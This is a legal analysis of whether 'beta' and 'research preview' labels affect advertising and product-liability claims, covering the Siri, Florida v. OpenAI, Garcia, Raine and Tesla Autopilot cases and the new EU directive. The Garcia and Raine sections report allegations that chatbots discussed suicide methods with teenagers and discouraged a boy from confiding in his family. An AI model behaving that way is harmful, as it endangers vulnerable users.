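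In July 2013, Judge Claudia Wilken of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to hold as a matter of law that Apple's notices about Siri's unfinished state defeated the buyers' claims in *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*. Apple's commercials did not mention that Siri was unfinished. On the website, the notice was often at the bottom of the page in much smaller type, away from the main description of what Siri could do. Wilken left Apple free to use the notices as a defense later, once there was evidence about them.

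That is the case's most direct judicial answer to whether a beta notice cures a misleading advertisement, but it carries limited weight. Wilken did not find that Apple had deceived anyone, and her view of the notices did not decide the outcome because she was dismissing the complaint for other reasons. Tushnet (2013), in *Siri, does this complaint state a claim?*, suggests that Wilken may have addressed the notices because she expected the buyers to file a revised complaint. The judge's reasoning is still hard to fault, because a person who has seen only a commercial has not seen a notice on a website.

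Wilken also rejected, in part, Apple's argument that its statements were puffery. She held that words such as "amazing" were puffery, but that Apple's portrayals of Siri doing particular things could support a claim because they described specific features of the product.

Wilken dismissed the buyers' first complaint as too vague but let them try again. Anyone who alleges fraud in federal court must give particulars, the "who, what, when, where, and how". The buyers had not identified the advertisements each of them relied on or explained how Siri fell short of them. They had not said, for example, whether it was always wrong, too slow, or only less consistent than in the commercials.

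The buyers' warranty claims failed too. Apple argued that a disclaimer in the phone's packaging had canceled the implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. As Tushnet explains, the court didn't need to decide whether the disclaimer worked, because the buyers did not allege that the iPhone was bad at its ordinary purpose of making calls, sending texts and running apps. They also accepted that Siri worked some of the time, and this warranty guarantees only a very basic level of fitness.

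In the new complaint, the buyers named the commercials and emails they had seen and alleged that these made them expect Siri to work "on a consistent basis". At the earlier hearing, Judge Wilken had asked whether working 90 percent of the time would be good enough, or 50 percent. The buyers never gave a figure or any other definition. In February 2014, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case for good (*In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation*, 2014). Wilken added that if "consistent" meant almost perfect, the claim would fail anyway, since reasonable viewers know that a company is unlikely to show failed attempts in its own commercials.

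In *In re iPhone 4S Consumer Litigation* (2016), two of the three judges on a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Apple's advertising was not misleading merely because Siri fell short of an expectation that the buyers had not defined. The short ruling does not bind later courts.

Judge Barry Silverman dissented. He thought the buyers had made a simpler claim, that Siri did not do what the commercials showed. He called Apple's argument that it had never promised consistency "baloney". A refrigerator commercial doesn't specifically promise that the refrigerator will consistently keep food cold either, he wrote, but any reasonable person would understand that it will. He thought Apple might later prove that an occasional mistake was acceptable, but that this should be decided on evidence.

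Apple won, but not because it had called Siri a beta. The word appears in the 2014 order only in the account of the facts, and it does not appear in the appeal ruling or the dissent. The only judge who considered the beta notices refused to treat them as an answer to the suit. The "sequences shortened" notice did not decide the case either, and it would have informed viewers only about Siri's speed, not its accuracy.

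The dissent seems right that the buyers had alleged enough to continue. Two successes out of seven is a poor result for commands copied from the product's own advertisement. But the refrigerator comparison is too simple, because people know how often a refrigerator should work, and in 2011 few could have known how often a voice assistant should understand them. A good beta notice might have helped Apple by giving buyers a realistic idea of what to expect, but Apple's notices didn't do that.

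The outcome also gives companies an awkward incentive, because Apple was safer showing Siri succeed without stating a success rate than it would have been if it had published one. In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had put the figure at 53 percent on general text, and Workado settled. A demonstration may give a regulator no such precise claim to disprove, even if it leaves viewers with much the same impression.

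### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) includes allegations about suicides, shootings, children's data and Altman's honesty, as well as advertising. The claim closest to the Siri case is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as able to do almost anything without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

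Florida's examples include a campaign called "Generations of Farming", in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnoses crop problems. In another, it helps a family tamale business with pricing, computer code and mechanical faults. The state also alleges that social media posts encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with managing their health care. According to Florida, none of these advertisements disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong or make things up. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

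The advertising campaigns for which Florida gives dates ran long after ChatGPT launched as a research preview, so the suit does not test that label. It is relevant to the later notice, shown to users on screen, that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Florida argues that people watching the advertisements do not see this notice.

Some of Florida's material on the overall impression is more specific than Apple's commercials. Florida quotes a July 2025 OpenAI announcement that ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks, which a court could check against test results. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is harder to classify, because it sounds like a boast but many listeners would also take it as a statement about how good the answers are. The farm and tamale advertisements are demonstrations, and OpenAI could quote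 the 2014 Siri order to argue that showing a product succeed is not a promise that it always will.

OpenAI can also reasonably argue that consumers already know AI makes mistakes. Most people in the survey by Google and the Ad Council knew this, and an advertisement is less likely to mislead people about a familiar fact. But people who know that AI is sometimes wrong may not know how often it is wrong about crops or symptoms. Florida also alleges that OpenAI aims some of its marketing at parents and teenagers, so a court could ask what a reasonable teenager would understand.

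Florida will probably find it easiest to show that the claim matters to people's choices, at least for the posts about health. Being free does not exempt a service, because Florida's statute covers anything of value that a company provides or distributes "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise". The state also argues that users pay OpenAI with their data. A free research preview could fall under the same definition.

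Much could depend on which decision the notice is supposed to inform. Florida would stress the decision to subscribe. For that decision, a sentence inside ChatGPT is much like the small print on Apple's website, because the advertisement has already influenced the customer. OpenAI would stress the decision to act on a particular answer, since the notice is on the same screen as the answer, about as close as a company can put it. The FTC's policy favors Florida here, because it treats a misleading first contact as a possible violation even if the customer learns the truth before paying.

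The Siri buyers' claims failed because they never set a standard. Florida cites a study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news misrepresented the content in some way, but that figure covers several chatbots, and the farm advertisement does not show news questions. Florida also cites a study in which people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people without it, which bears more directly on the posts about health care. Neither study shows that OpenAI promised a particular level of accuracy, so OpenAI could still make Apple's argument.

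Florida has some advantages that the iPhone buyers lacked. Its test is whether a practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, so the case doesn't depend on which commercial a particular customer saw. The federal pleading rule that ended the Siri case also doesn't bind a Florida state court, although Florida has a similar rule for fraud. The state is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation and orders to change OpenAI's conduct.

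The complaint also alleges unfair practices, which Florida law prohibits separately from deceptive ones. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh, so a company could describe its product truthfully and still lose on this claim. Florida alleges that neither users nor "innocent bystanders" can avoid ChatGPT's dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. This is exaggerated for errors, since OpenAI does tell users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The allegation is more plausible for the other dangers in the complaint. The notice about mistakes doesn't warn users that a chatbot may encourage self-harm, and bystanders don't read it at all.

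### The state of the Florida case

OpenAI's reported answer so far has been that the suit belongs in federal court, where it was before Judge Aileen Cannon by July. Part of Florida's complaint relies on a federal law on children's online privacy. The state replied that many of its claims, including those about reliability and safety warnings, had nothing to do with that law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

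In September, Florida won the case's return to state court because the federal court lacked jurisdiction over the state-law claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The federal court did not decide whether the advertisements were misleading.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. It also wants to keep minors off the service and prevent OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If the court granted the first request, OpenAI might have to put accuracy notices in its advertisements, where the Siri ruling suggests they would matter most. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit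 against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation.

### Other regulators

No regulator appears to have brought a case in 2025 or 2026 in which an AI company defended itself with a beta or experimental notice. The Workado case was about an accuracy figure, and California's suit against OpenAI is about safeguards during testing.

In the closest case, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek in June 2025. It suspected that DeepSeek was not warning users clearly or promptly enough that its chatbot could make things up. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings, so it never ruled on whether the original warnings broke the law. But its objection, that the warnings were not clear or immediate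 enough, also applies to Apple's beta notices.

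## Product liability: does a label change what counts as a defect?

A company that describes an AI system honestly can still be liable when the system injures someone. Under strict liability, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company misled anyone or was careless. A preview label can still affect the result, because some tests for a defect depend partly on what people expected or what the maker told them. A US court will apply those tests only if it first accepts that the AI system is a product.

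### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on that point concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's owner, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies had released the service as a public beta in September 2022, and the chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up.

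Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the design-defect claim, arguing that Character.AI was a service and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, that software isn't a tangible good. US courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products, so someone who is hurt after following a book's advice usually can't bring a strict liability claim against the publisher. But courts accept such claims about the thing that carries the words. In one Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about its design rather than any message in it.

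In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando applied the same distinction to Character.AI. Garcia had complained about both what the characters said to her son and how the company had built the app. She alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to use human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

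The line between a chatbot's design and its words is hard to draw, because its words result from how the company trained and built it. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts accept this, plaintiffs can attribute many harmful answers to a missing safeguard. A stricter court might say that such plaintiffs are complaining about the chatbot's words rather than its design.

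Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the US Constitution would protect. She had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective. The beta label and the notice about made-up characters played no part in her reasoning on whether the app was a product.

She also let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged component maker. Garcia claimed that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and provided the computing services it needed. A developer can therefore face a product claim over another company's chatbot, whatever label that company puts on it.

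The case never reached a jury. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, presents Garcia as extending to chatbots an approach courts had already taken to social media. That is a fair reading, but one trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases after it

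In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April. His parents alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It blamed misuse of ChatGPT, saying its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm. It said ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help. It also cited a clause under which use of the service is "at your sole risk".

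No court appears to have decided yet in *Raine* whether ChatGPT's design was defective, and other suits are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI is also asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

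OpenAI had stopped calling ChatGPT a research preview long before these deaths. None of the cases against the company therefore tests the label's effect, but they show where a company would try to use one.

### What an ordinary consumer expects

US states use two main tests for a design defect. The older one comes from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts have adopted. Under this test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's supreme court reaffirmed the test in 2015.

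A label is most likely to help a company here, because it can lower people's expectations. The company could argue that nobody expects a research preview to be as safe as a finished product, and that most people already know AI makes mistakes, as the Google and Ad Council survey found.

But expecting mistakes is different from expecting a particular danger. Someone who has read that a chatbot is a preview may expect it to get a date wrong or stop working for an hour, which is roughly what OpenAI's staff say they had in mind with ChatGPT. They wouldn't necessarily expect it to help a distressed teenager plan a suicide. The label would have to change what ordinary people think about that danger, and the word "preview" gives them no information about it.

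The test is also based on what ordinary consumers expect, including those who didn't notice the label. A company that markets a chatbot to teenagers may have to meet teenagers' expectations. Courts also commonly let injured bystanders sue, even though they never saw the label.

This test can also be too lenient on manufacturers. A product that everyone knows is dangerous may pass even though the maker could easily have made it safer. A company could therefore reduce the chance that its chatbot is found defective by making its dangers widely known.

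California limits the problem by using the consumer expectations test only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Its supreme court set that rule in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a crash. A judge could easily decide that jurors have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be, especially a new one. The jury would then have to weigh the design's risks against its benefits.

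### Whether a safer design was reasonable

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the main test for a defective design is whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to show that such an alternative existed. In California, by contrast, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

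For a chatbot, the alternative might be an age check, or a system that ends conversations about suicide and directs the user to a person who can help. Companies have since adopted some similar measures. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character Technologies stopped minors from having open-ended chats that November. Courts usually don't accept a later improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective, since that would discourage improvements. They may still allow evidence of the improvement if the company claims that the safer design was impossible.

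Besides costing money to engineer, safeguards can prevent legitimate uses. A filter that stops every conversation about suicide would block a novelist, and might turn away a person who finds it easier to talk to a chatbot than to a doctor. OpenAI mentioned a similar trade-off when it launched ChatGPT. A jury can consider these losses.

A warning counts in this comparison too, but it does not replace a safer design that the company could reasonably have adopted. The commentary to the third *Restatement* explains that much of the danger remains because people may miss a warning, forget it or become distracted. For example, a machine guard still protects a tired worker who has forgotten the warning sign.

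The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a slightly larger wheel, despite a prominent label on the tire that warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The tire exploded and injured him badly. The court upheld a finding that the tire's design was defective because a stronger tire edge, which other tire makers already used, would have made the explosion much less likely. The label named the danger, illustrated it and described what to do, so it was a far better warning than "research preview".

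The commentary to section 402A, an older authority, favors companies. It lets a seller assume that people will read and follow a warning, and treats a product as not defective if it is safe when they follow it. Some courts still apply this rule, but the Texas court refused to. AI notices had weak effects in experiments, which supports that court's choice.

### What a label would have to achieve

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot as a research preview and expects it to cause $10 million of harm, weighting each possible injury by its probability. A safeguard that would prevent all of that harm costs $2 million, including any loss of usefulness. A label costs almost nothing and would reduce the harm by a tenth by making some people more careful.

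The label is worth having because it prevents $1 million of harm. But $9 million of harm remains, and the safeguard would prevent it for $2 million, a net gain of $7 million, so the company can't reasonably leave the safeguard out. Doing so would be reasonable only if the label cut the harm by more than 80%, leaving less than $2 million for the safeguard to prevent.

Real safeguards rarely prevent everything. If *H* is the expected harm without either measure, *r* the share that the label prevents, *s* the share of the remaining harm that the safeguard prevents and *C* the safeguard's cost, the safeguard is worth adding when

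*C* < *s* × (1 − *r*) × *H*.

The table applies this to safeguards of different quality, all costing $2 million.

| Share of remaining harm the safeguard prevents | Harm prevented if there is no label | Harm prevented if the label has already cut harm by a tenth | Label effect needed to make the safeguard not worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $9 million | More than 80% |
| 50% | $5 million | $4.5 million | More than 60% |
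| 25% | $2.5 million | $2.25 million | More than 20% |
| 20% | $2 million | $1.8 million | Any effect |

A label with a modest effect can therefore change the answer only when the safeguard would be barely worth its cost without the label. The formula also assumes that the label reduces every kind of harm equally. If the label mostly helps careful adults while the safeguard mostly protects children, the label reduces the safeguard's value even less.

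Jurors don't usually work through a formula, and the parties would dispute every number in it, starting with the value of a life. The companies would need evidence of a very large effect, and no published experiment on AI warnings suggests one.

### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker didn't warn people properly, even if no safer design was available. In that kind of claim, the plaintiff is challenging the notice itself. A warning is adequate only if it reaches the people at risk and describes the danger. A parent who read "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would learn nothing about emotional dependence or self-harm.

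OpenAI could have given a more useful warning. In August 2025, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A parent who had known this earlier could have asked to see a child's chats or limited how long the child used ChatGPT.

The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Conway explained in *Garcia* that, under Florida law, plaintiffs usually can't show this if they never read the existing warning or already knew the danger. Conway let the claim continue because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known how dangerous it was.

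This rule gives companies a rather perverse advantage, because a notice that nobody reads can still help to defeat a claim. Some courts avoid that result when the plaintiff argues that the notice was too hard to see. The rule defeats only the claim about warnings, so the same plaintiff can still argue that the design was defective.

A company's research can also count against it, and a preview is likely to produce many internal reports about a model's risks. Conway found that Character Technologies and Google owed users a duty of care, relying on allegations that they knew the dangers and had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public. On the separate claim that Google had aided wrongdoing, she pointed to alleged internal reports about the risks of Google's own chatbot model.

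### Users who knew the danger

A company may argue that the injured person assumed the risk. In its traditional form, this defense requires the person to have understood the particular danger and chosen to face it, so knowing that a product is unfinished isn't enough.

A detailed warning can sometimes give a user the knowledge that an assumption-of-risk defense requires, but the words "research preview" could not. Anthropic's safety advice about Cowork might be enough for a user who read and understood it. Many states no longer treat assumption of risk as a complete defense and instead reduce damages through comparative fault.

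A label could affect damages most through comparative fault. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and would put 40% of the blame on the user, but raises that share to 55% because the user ignored a clear notice. The higher share would cut the award from $600,000 to $450,000 in California and to nothing in Florida, where since 2023 a person who is more than half to blame for their own injury generally can't recover damages.

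The company would still have to persuade the jury that ignoring the notice was careless. That is harder if the notice was vague, the user was a child, or the product encouraged people to trust it. Jurors had to divide the blame in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot system.

### Products that cannot be made safe

The law makes an exception for some products that are useful but unavoidably dangerous. The standard example in the commentary to section 402A is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injuries but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. The maker of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepared the product properly and gave a proper warning.

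The same commentary mentions new and experimental drugs, which doctors may have good reason to use before anyone can be sure they are safe. This is the closest US product liability comes to a rule for research previews. An AI company could argue that no one knows how to build a chatbot that never makes things up, that the benefits of its own chatbot justify releasing it, and that it uses the label to tell people the chatbot is experimental.

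The argument has some force for errors that nobody can yet prevent. It doesn't cover dangers that the company could have reduced, such as those from a missing age check. The exception requires a proper warning, so a vague label wouldn't satisfy it. Courts have mostly kept the exception to medical products, which usually reach patients through a doctor after regulated trials. ChatGPT's first users had neither safeguard, and few of them needed a chatbot as urgently as someone exposed to rabies needs the vaccine.

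### Disclaimers for personal injury

Under section 18 of the third *Restatement*, a disclaimer, waiver or similar term from the seller of a new product doesn't block or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for injuries to people. The seller therefore can't avoid these tests in such cases by having users agree not to sue.

The American Law Institute reasons that ordinary consumers have too little information and bargaining power to negotiate fairly over such risks. Users of a preview have even less information. The company releases it partly because it doesn't yet know how the system will behave, so users can hardly know what they are agreeing to. Most users also can't negotiate the terms and must either accept them or go without the service.

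A reasonable argument on the other side is that adults may want early access to an experimental tool enough to give up some protection, and a company that can't make that bargain may delay a useful product. The commentary leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could accept less protection in return for some benefit. A hospital group negotiating a trial might qualify, but someone clicking past a notice to use a free chatbot would not.

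The *Restatement* becomes law only where courts adopt it, but many states already had a similar rule. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) that a dealer's limits on its contractual liability didn't matter to a strict liability claim for personal injury. If the court in *Raine* accepts that ChatGPT is a product, this rule is a serious obstacle to OpenAI using its "at your sole risk" clause against the product claims. Section 18 doesn't cover customers who have only lost money, so a cap on liability in the company's terms may still be decisive for them.

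### The new European directive

Whether software is a product will soon matter much less in Europe. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly includes software, whether installed or used over the internet, and its introductory text treats AI developers as manufacturers. It replaces a 1985 law that left software's status uncertain.

A release label does little to keep a system outside the new directive. The directive applies when a company first supplies a product in the EU as part of its business, even if the product is free, and it has no exception for betas. A company that tests a model only on its own staff could argue that it has not yet supplied it, but a company that opens a free preview to the European public would struggle to make that argument. Free and open-source software is exempt only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial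 activity.

The usual ten-year limit on claims runs from the product's first supply, so it starts with the preview. Moving the product to general availability doesn't restart the limit, but a later substantial modification by the company does.

It is still unclear whether the new directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's words. The directive's introduction says that information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the contents of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's highest court held under the earlier law that printing a column with harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's answer is probably more like the behavior of software than like that column, since the program creates the answer when it runs. But an AI company could argue otherwise, and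 no court has yet applied the new directive to the question.

### How European courts will judge a defect

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the company presents and labels the product, and what instructions it gives
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it, including some kinds of misuse
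- whether it can learn or gain new features after release
- the needs of the people it is meant for
- safety rules, recalls and other official action

A preview label is part of a product's presentation, so a court can consider it. But according to the directive's introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The standard is the safety the public at large is entitled to expect, so one user's low expectations don't determine whether a product is defective. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior also remains liable for the harm that behavior causes.

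The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to disprove the defect or the link. Reports from a preview could be important evidence.

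A developer's best argument may be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive allows this defense, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. OpenAI could not have used it for the plausible but wrong answers it described in its own launch announcement. The defense might also fail for a flaw the company missed, if further testing could have revealed it. As long as the company can still update its software, knowledge that emerges after release also counts, so users' reports can defeat the defense. Calling the system experimental doesn't change this standard, even if the description is accurate.

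A company can't contract out of its liability to the injured person. Section 18 sets the same rule for personal injury in the United States. The injured person's carelessness can reduce or remove the damages, but a third party's act can't. If an attacker exploits a defect in a preview agent to delete a family's photographs, the company still owes the full damages. It might owe less, or nothing, if the injured user ignored specific advice.

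Only some kinds of loss count.

| Loss caused by a defective AI system | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a home or a private car | Yes |
| Loss of personal files | Yes, unless the owner can restore them for free |
| Loss of files used for work, even if only partly | No |
| Damage to equipment used only for work | No |
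| Money lost by following bad financial advice | No |
| Invasion of privacy or discrimination, without another covered loss | No |

These gaps matter because many of the errors that preview notices mention cost people money without injuring them. Those people would need to rely on other laws, such as contract or data protection law, where a disclaimer might have more effect.

### When the European rules start

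The new rules apply from December 9, 2026. The published text originally covered only products released after that date, but Baird (2026) reports that a correction added products released on the day itself. Earlier products stay under the old law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification after the start date may bring them under the new rules. Putting a new model in an existing chatbot could have this effect if it changes what the product does in a way the company's first risk assessment didn't foresee and also changes or increases the danger.

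EU countries must write the directive into national law, and many were late. In September 2026, Baird counted three that had finished and twelve more with draft legislation. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The law covers apps and AI systems from December 9, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a technology site. Austria's government consulted on a draft until November 12 but had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

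EU countries are supposed to adopt the same level of protection, but the directive lets them restrict the defense for undiscoverable defects. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts already differed on this defense, as well as on compensation for non-financial harm and the disclosure of evidence. The defense most relevant to an experimental system may therefore succeed in only some countries.

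Missing the deadline matters to injured people because an individual generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. If that wasn't enough, an injured person might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for its delay.

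## Tesla's Autopilot: a beta feature before juries

The closest evidence of how jurors treat an unfinished AI product comes from Tesla's cars, because no jury appears to have decided whether a chatbot was defective. Tesla called part of its Autopilot system a beta and sold it to ordinary drivers. In trials over two fatal crashes in 2019, one jury found for Tesla and another put a third of the fault on the company.

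### What Tesla told drivers

Autopilot in the 2019 cars combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Tesla labelled only Autosteer a beta. Engineers class Autopilot as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Full Self-Driving, a separate and more expensive package, later had its own beta version.

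The table shows what Tesla told drivers, as described in *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling in *Benavides v. Tesla* by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

| Where | What Tesla told the driver | Mention of injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen, before first use | Enable Autosteer only if willing to pay close attention and override it at any time | No |
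| Display, each time Autosteer starts | Keep hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over | No |
| Display, after six seconds of pressing the accelerator | The cruise control will not brake | No |
| Owner's manual | Use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, and never where there may be pedestrians or cyclists | Yes |

Drivers therefore had to accept a duty to pay attention before they could use Autosteer. Tesla didn't explain in any of these messages what was still unfinished about it. Tesla also didn't enforce the manual's limits, so drivers could activate Autopilot on two-lane country roads with stop signs and pedestrians.

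### Molander: a buyer who did not know

Micah Lee bought a Model 3 in May 2019. Seven weeks later, the car swerved off a California highway and hit a palm tree. Lee died, and his passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, were severely injured.

Lawyers for the passengers and Lee's estate wrote in MLG Attorneys at Law's *Plaintiffs' and Cross-Complainant's Trial Brief* (2023) that Lee had not known Autopilot was in beta. They conceded that Tesla's manual called Autosteer a beta, but argued that Tesla had never properly explained to drivers that this meant the feature wasn't ready. They also argued that Tesla should have finished testing the feature before releasing it to the public.

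These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If a fuller explanation would have been enough, selling a beta was not wrong in itself. An explanation would also have helped Lee only if it had mentioned the danger his estate alleged, that the car might turn sharply off the road at highway speed. Someone who knew only that Autosteer was unfinished would hardly have expected that.

At trial, the parties disagreed about whether Autopilot was even on. Tesla said it was not and suggested that Lee had been drinking, had not been paying attention or had fallen asleep. The plaintiffs relied on the car's crash recorder, which showed a steady speed with no pressure on the accelerator.

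In October 2023, the jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, meaning that it matched Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had made their beta argument as part of a separate claim about the design itself, so the verdict doesn't show that the jurors thought the label had warned Lee or excused Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, a faculty blog post, describes the jury as having "no trouble" clearing Tesla, but three jurors disagreed.

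### Benavides: a driver who knew his job

The victims in the second case were bystanders. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on a country road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and going 62. He dropped his phone, bent down to find it, and drove through a stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

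Tesla drew much of its defense from McGee's testimony. He said he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely even when it was on, and that he, not the car, had to react to stop signs. If he had looked up, he could have seen the intersection clearly from at least 1,000 feet away.

But McGee also said he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom wrote in her June 2025 order that a juror could reasonably accept both statements. A driver can be responsible for the car and still expect Autopilot to step in. A notice that makes users responsible may therefore leave them with a mistaken idea of what the system will do.

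Tesla's records of McGee's driving were just as important. Autopilot locked drivers out for the rest of a trip if they ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, and McGee had 23 lockouts in the three months he owned the car. He got around them by pulling over and shifting into park and then back into drive, which took two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already been locked out once, and one more warning chime would have locked him out again.

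Few chatbot users will see as many warnings as McGee did. Tesla could argue that he was reckless despite them, while the plaintiffs could argue that Tesla's own data showed the warnings weren't working. The plaintiffs' argument is stronger because Tesla could have made the lockouts harder to escape. One of their experts proposed a one-week suspension, and Bloom noted that Tesla had since adopted one.

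### The word "beta" in the order

The plaintiffs tried to use the beta label as evidence of a defect. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, wrote that Tesla had let McGee take a significant personal risk by using beta software in a car. Bloom excluded that opinion because Moore hadn't explained why a beta would be more dangerous than a finished version or shown that carmakers agreed on what the word meant. She quoted a dictionary definition, "nearly complete but not yet ready for release", but Moore had offered no evidence that Tesla used the word in that sense.

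Moore also claimed that people who test beta software generally have to accept whatever goes wrong, but Bloom found no evidence in Moore's report that Tesla had asked drivers to do this. By her reasoning, if "beta" is too vague to prove that a product was dangerous, a company would also find it hard to prove from the label alone that a customer accepted the danger.

Bloom still left the plaintiffs' other expert, Mary Cummings, free to testify about beta software, because Tesla had not challenged what she wrote about it. Cummings had admitted that she had no study showing that Tesla's beta message confused drivers. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have warned people more clearly that Autopilot was still in beta. Bloom let their warning claim go to the jury, but for other reasons. In the final part of her order, "beta" appears only in the list of excluded testimony.

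### Why the warnings were not enough

Bloom described the messages on the car's screen as "more akin to instructions than warnings". Under Florida law, an adequate warning has to make clear what could happen to someone who ignores it. Tesla's screen messages told drivers to pay attention but didn't mention injury or death.

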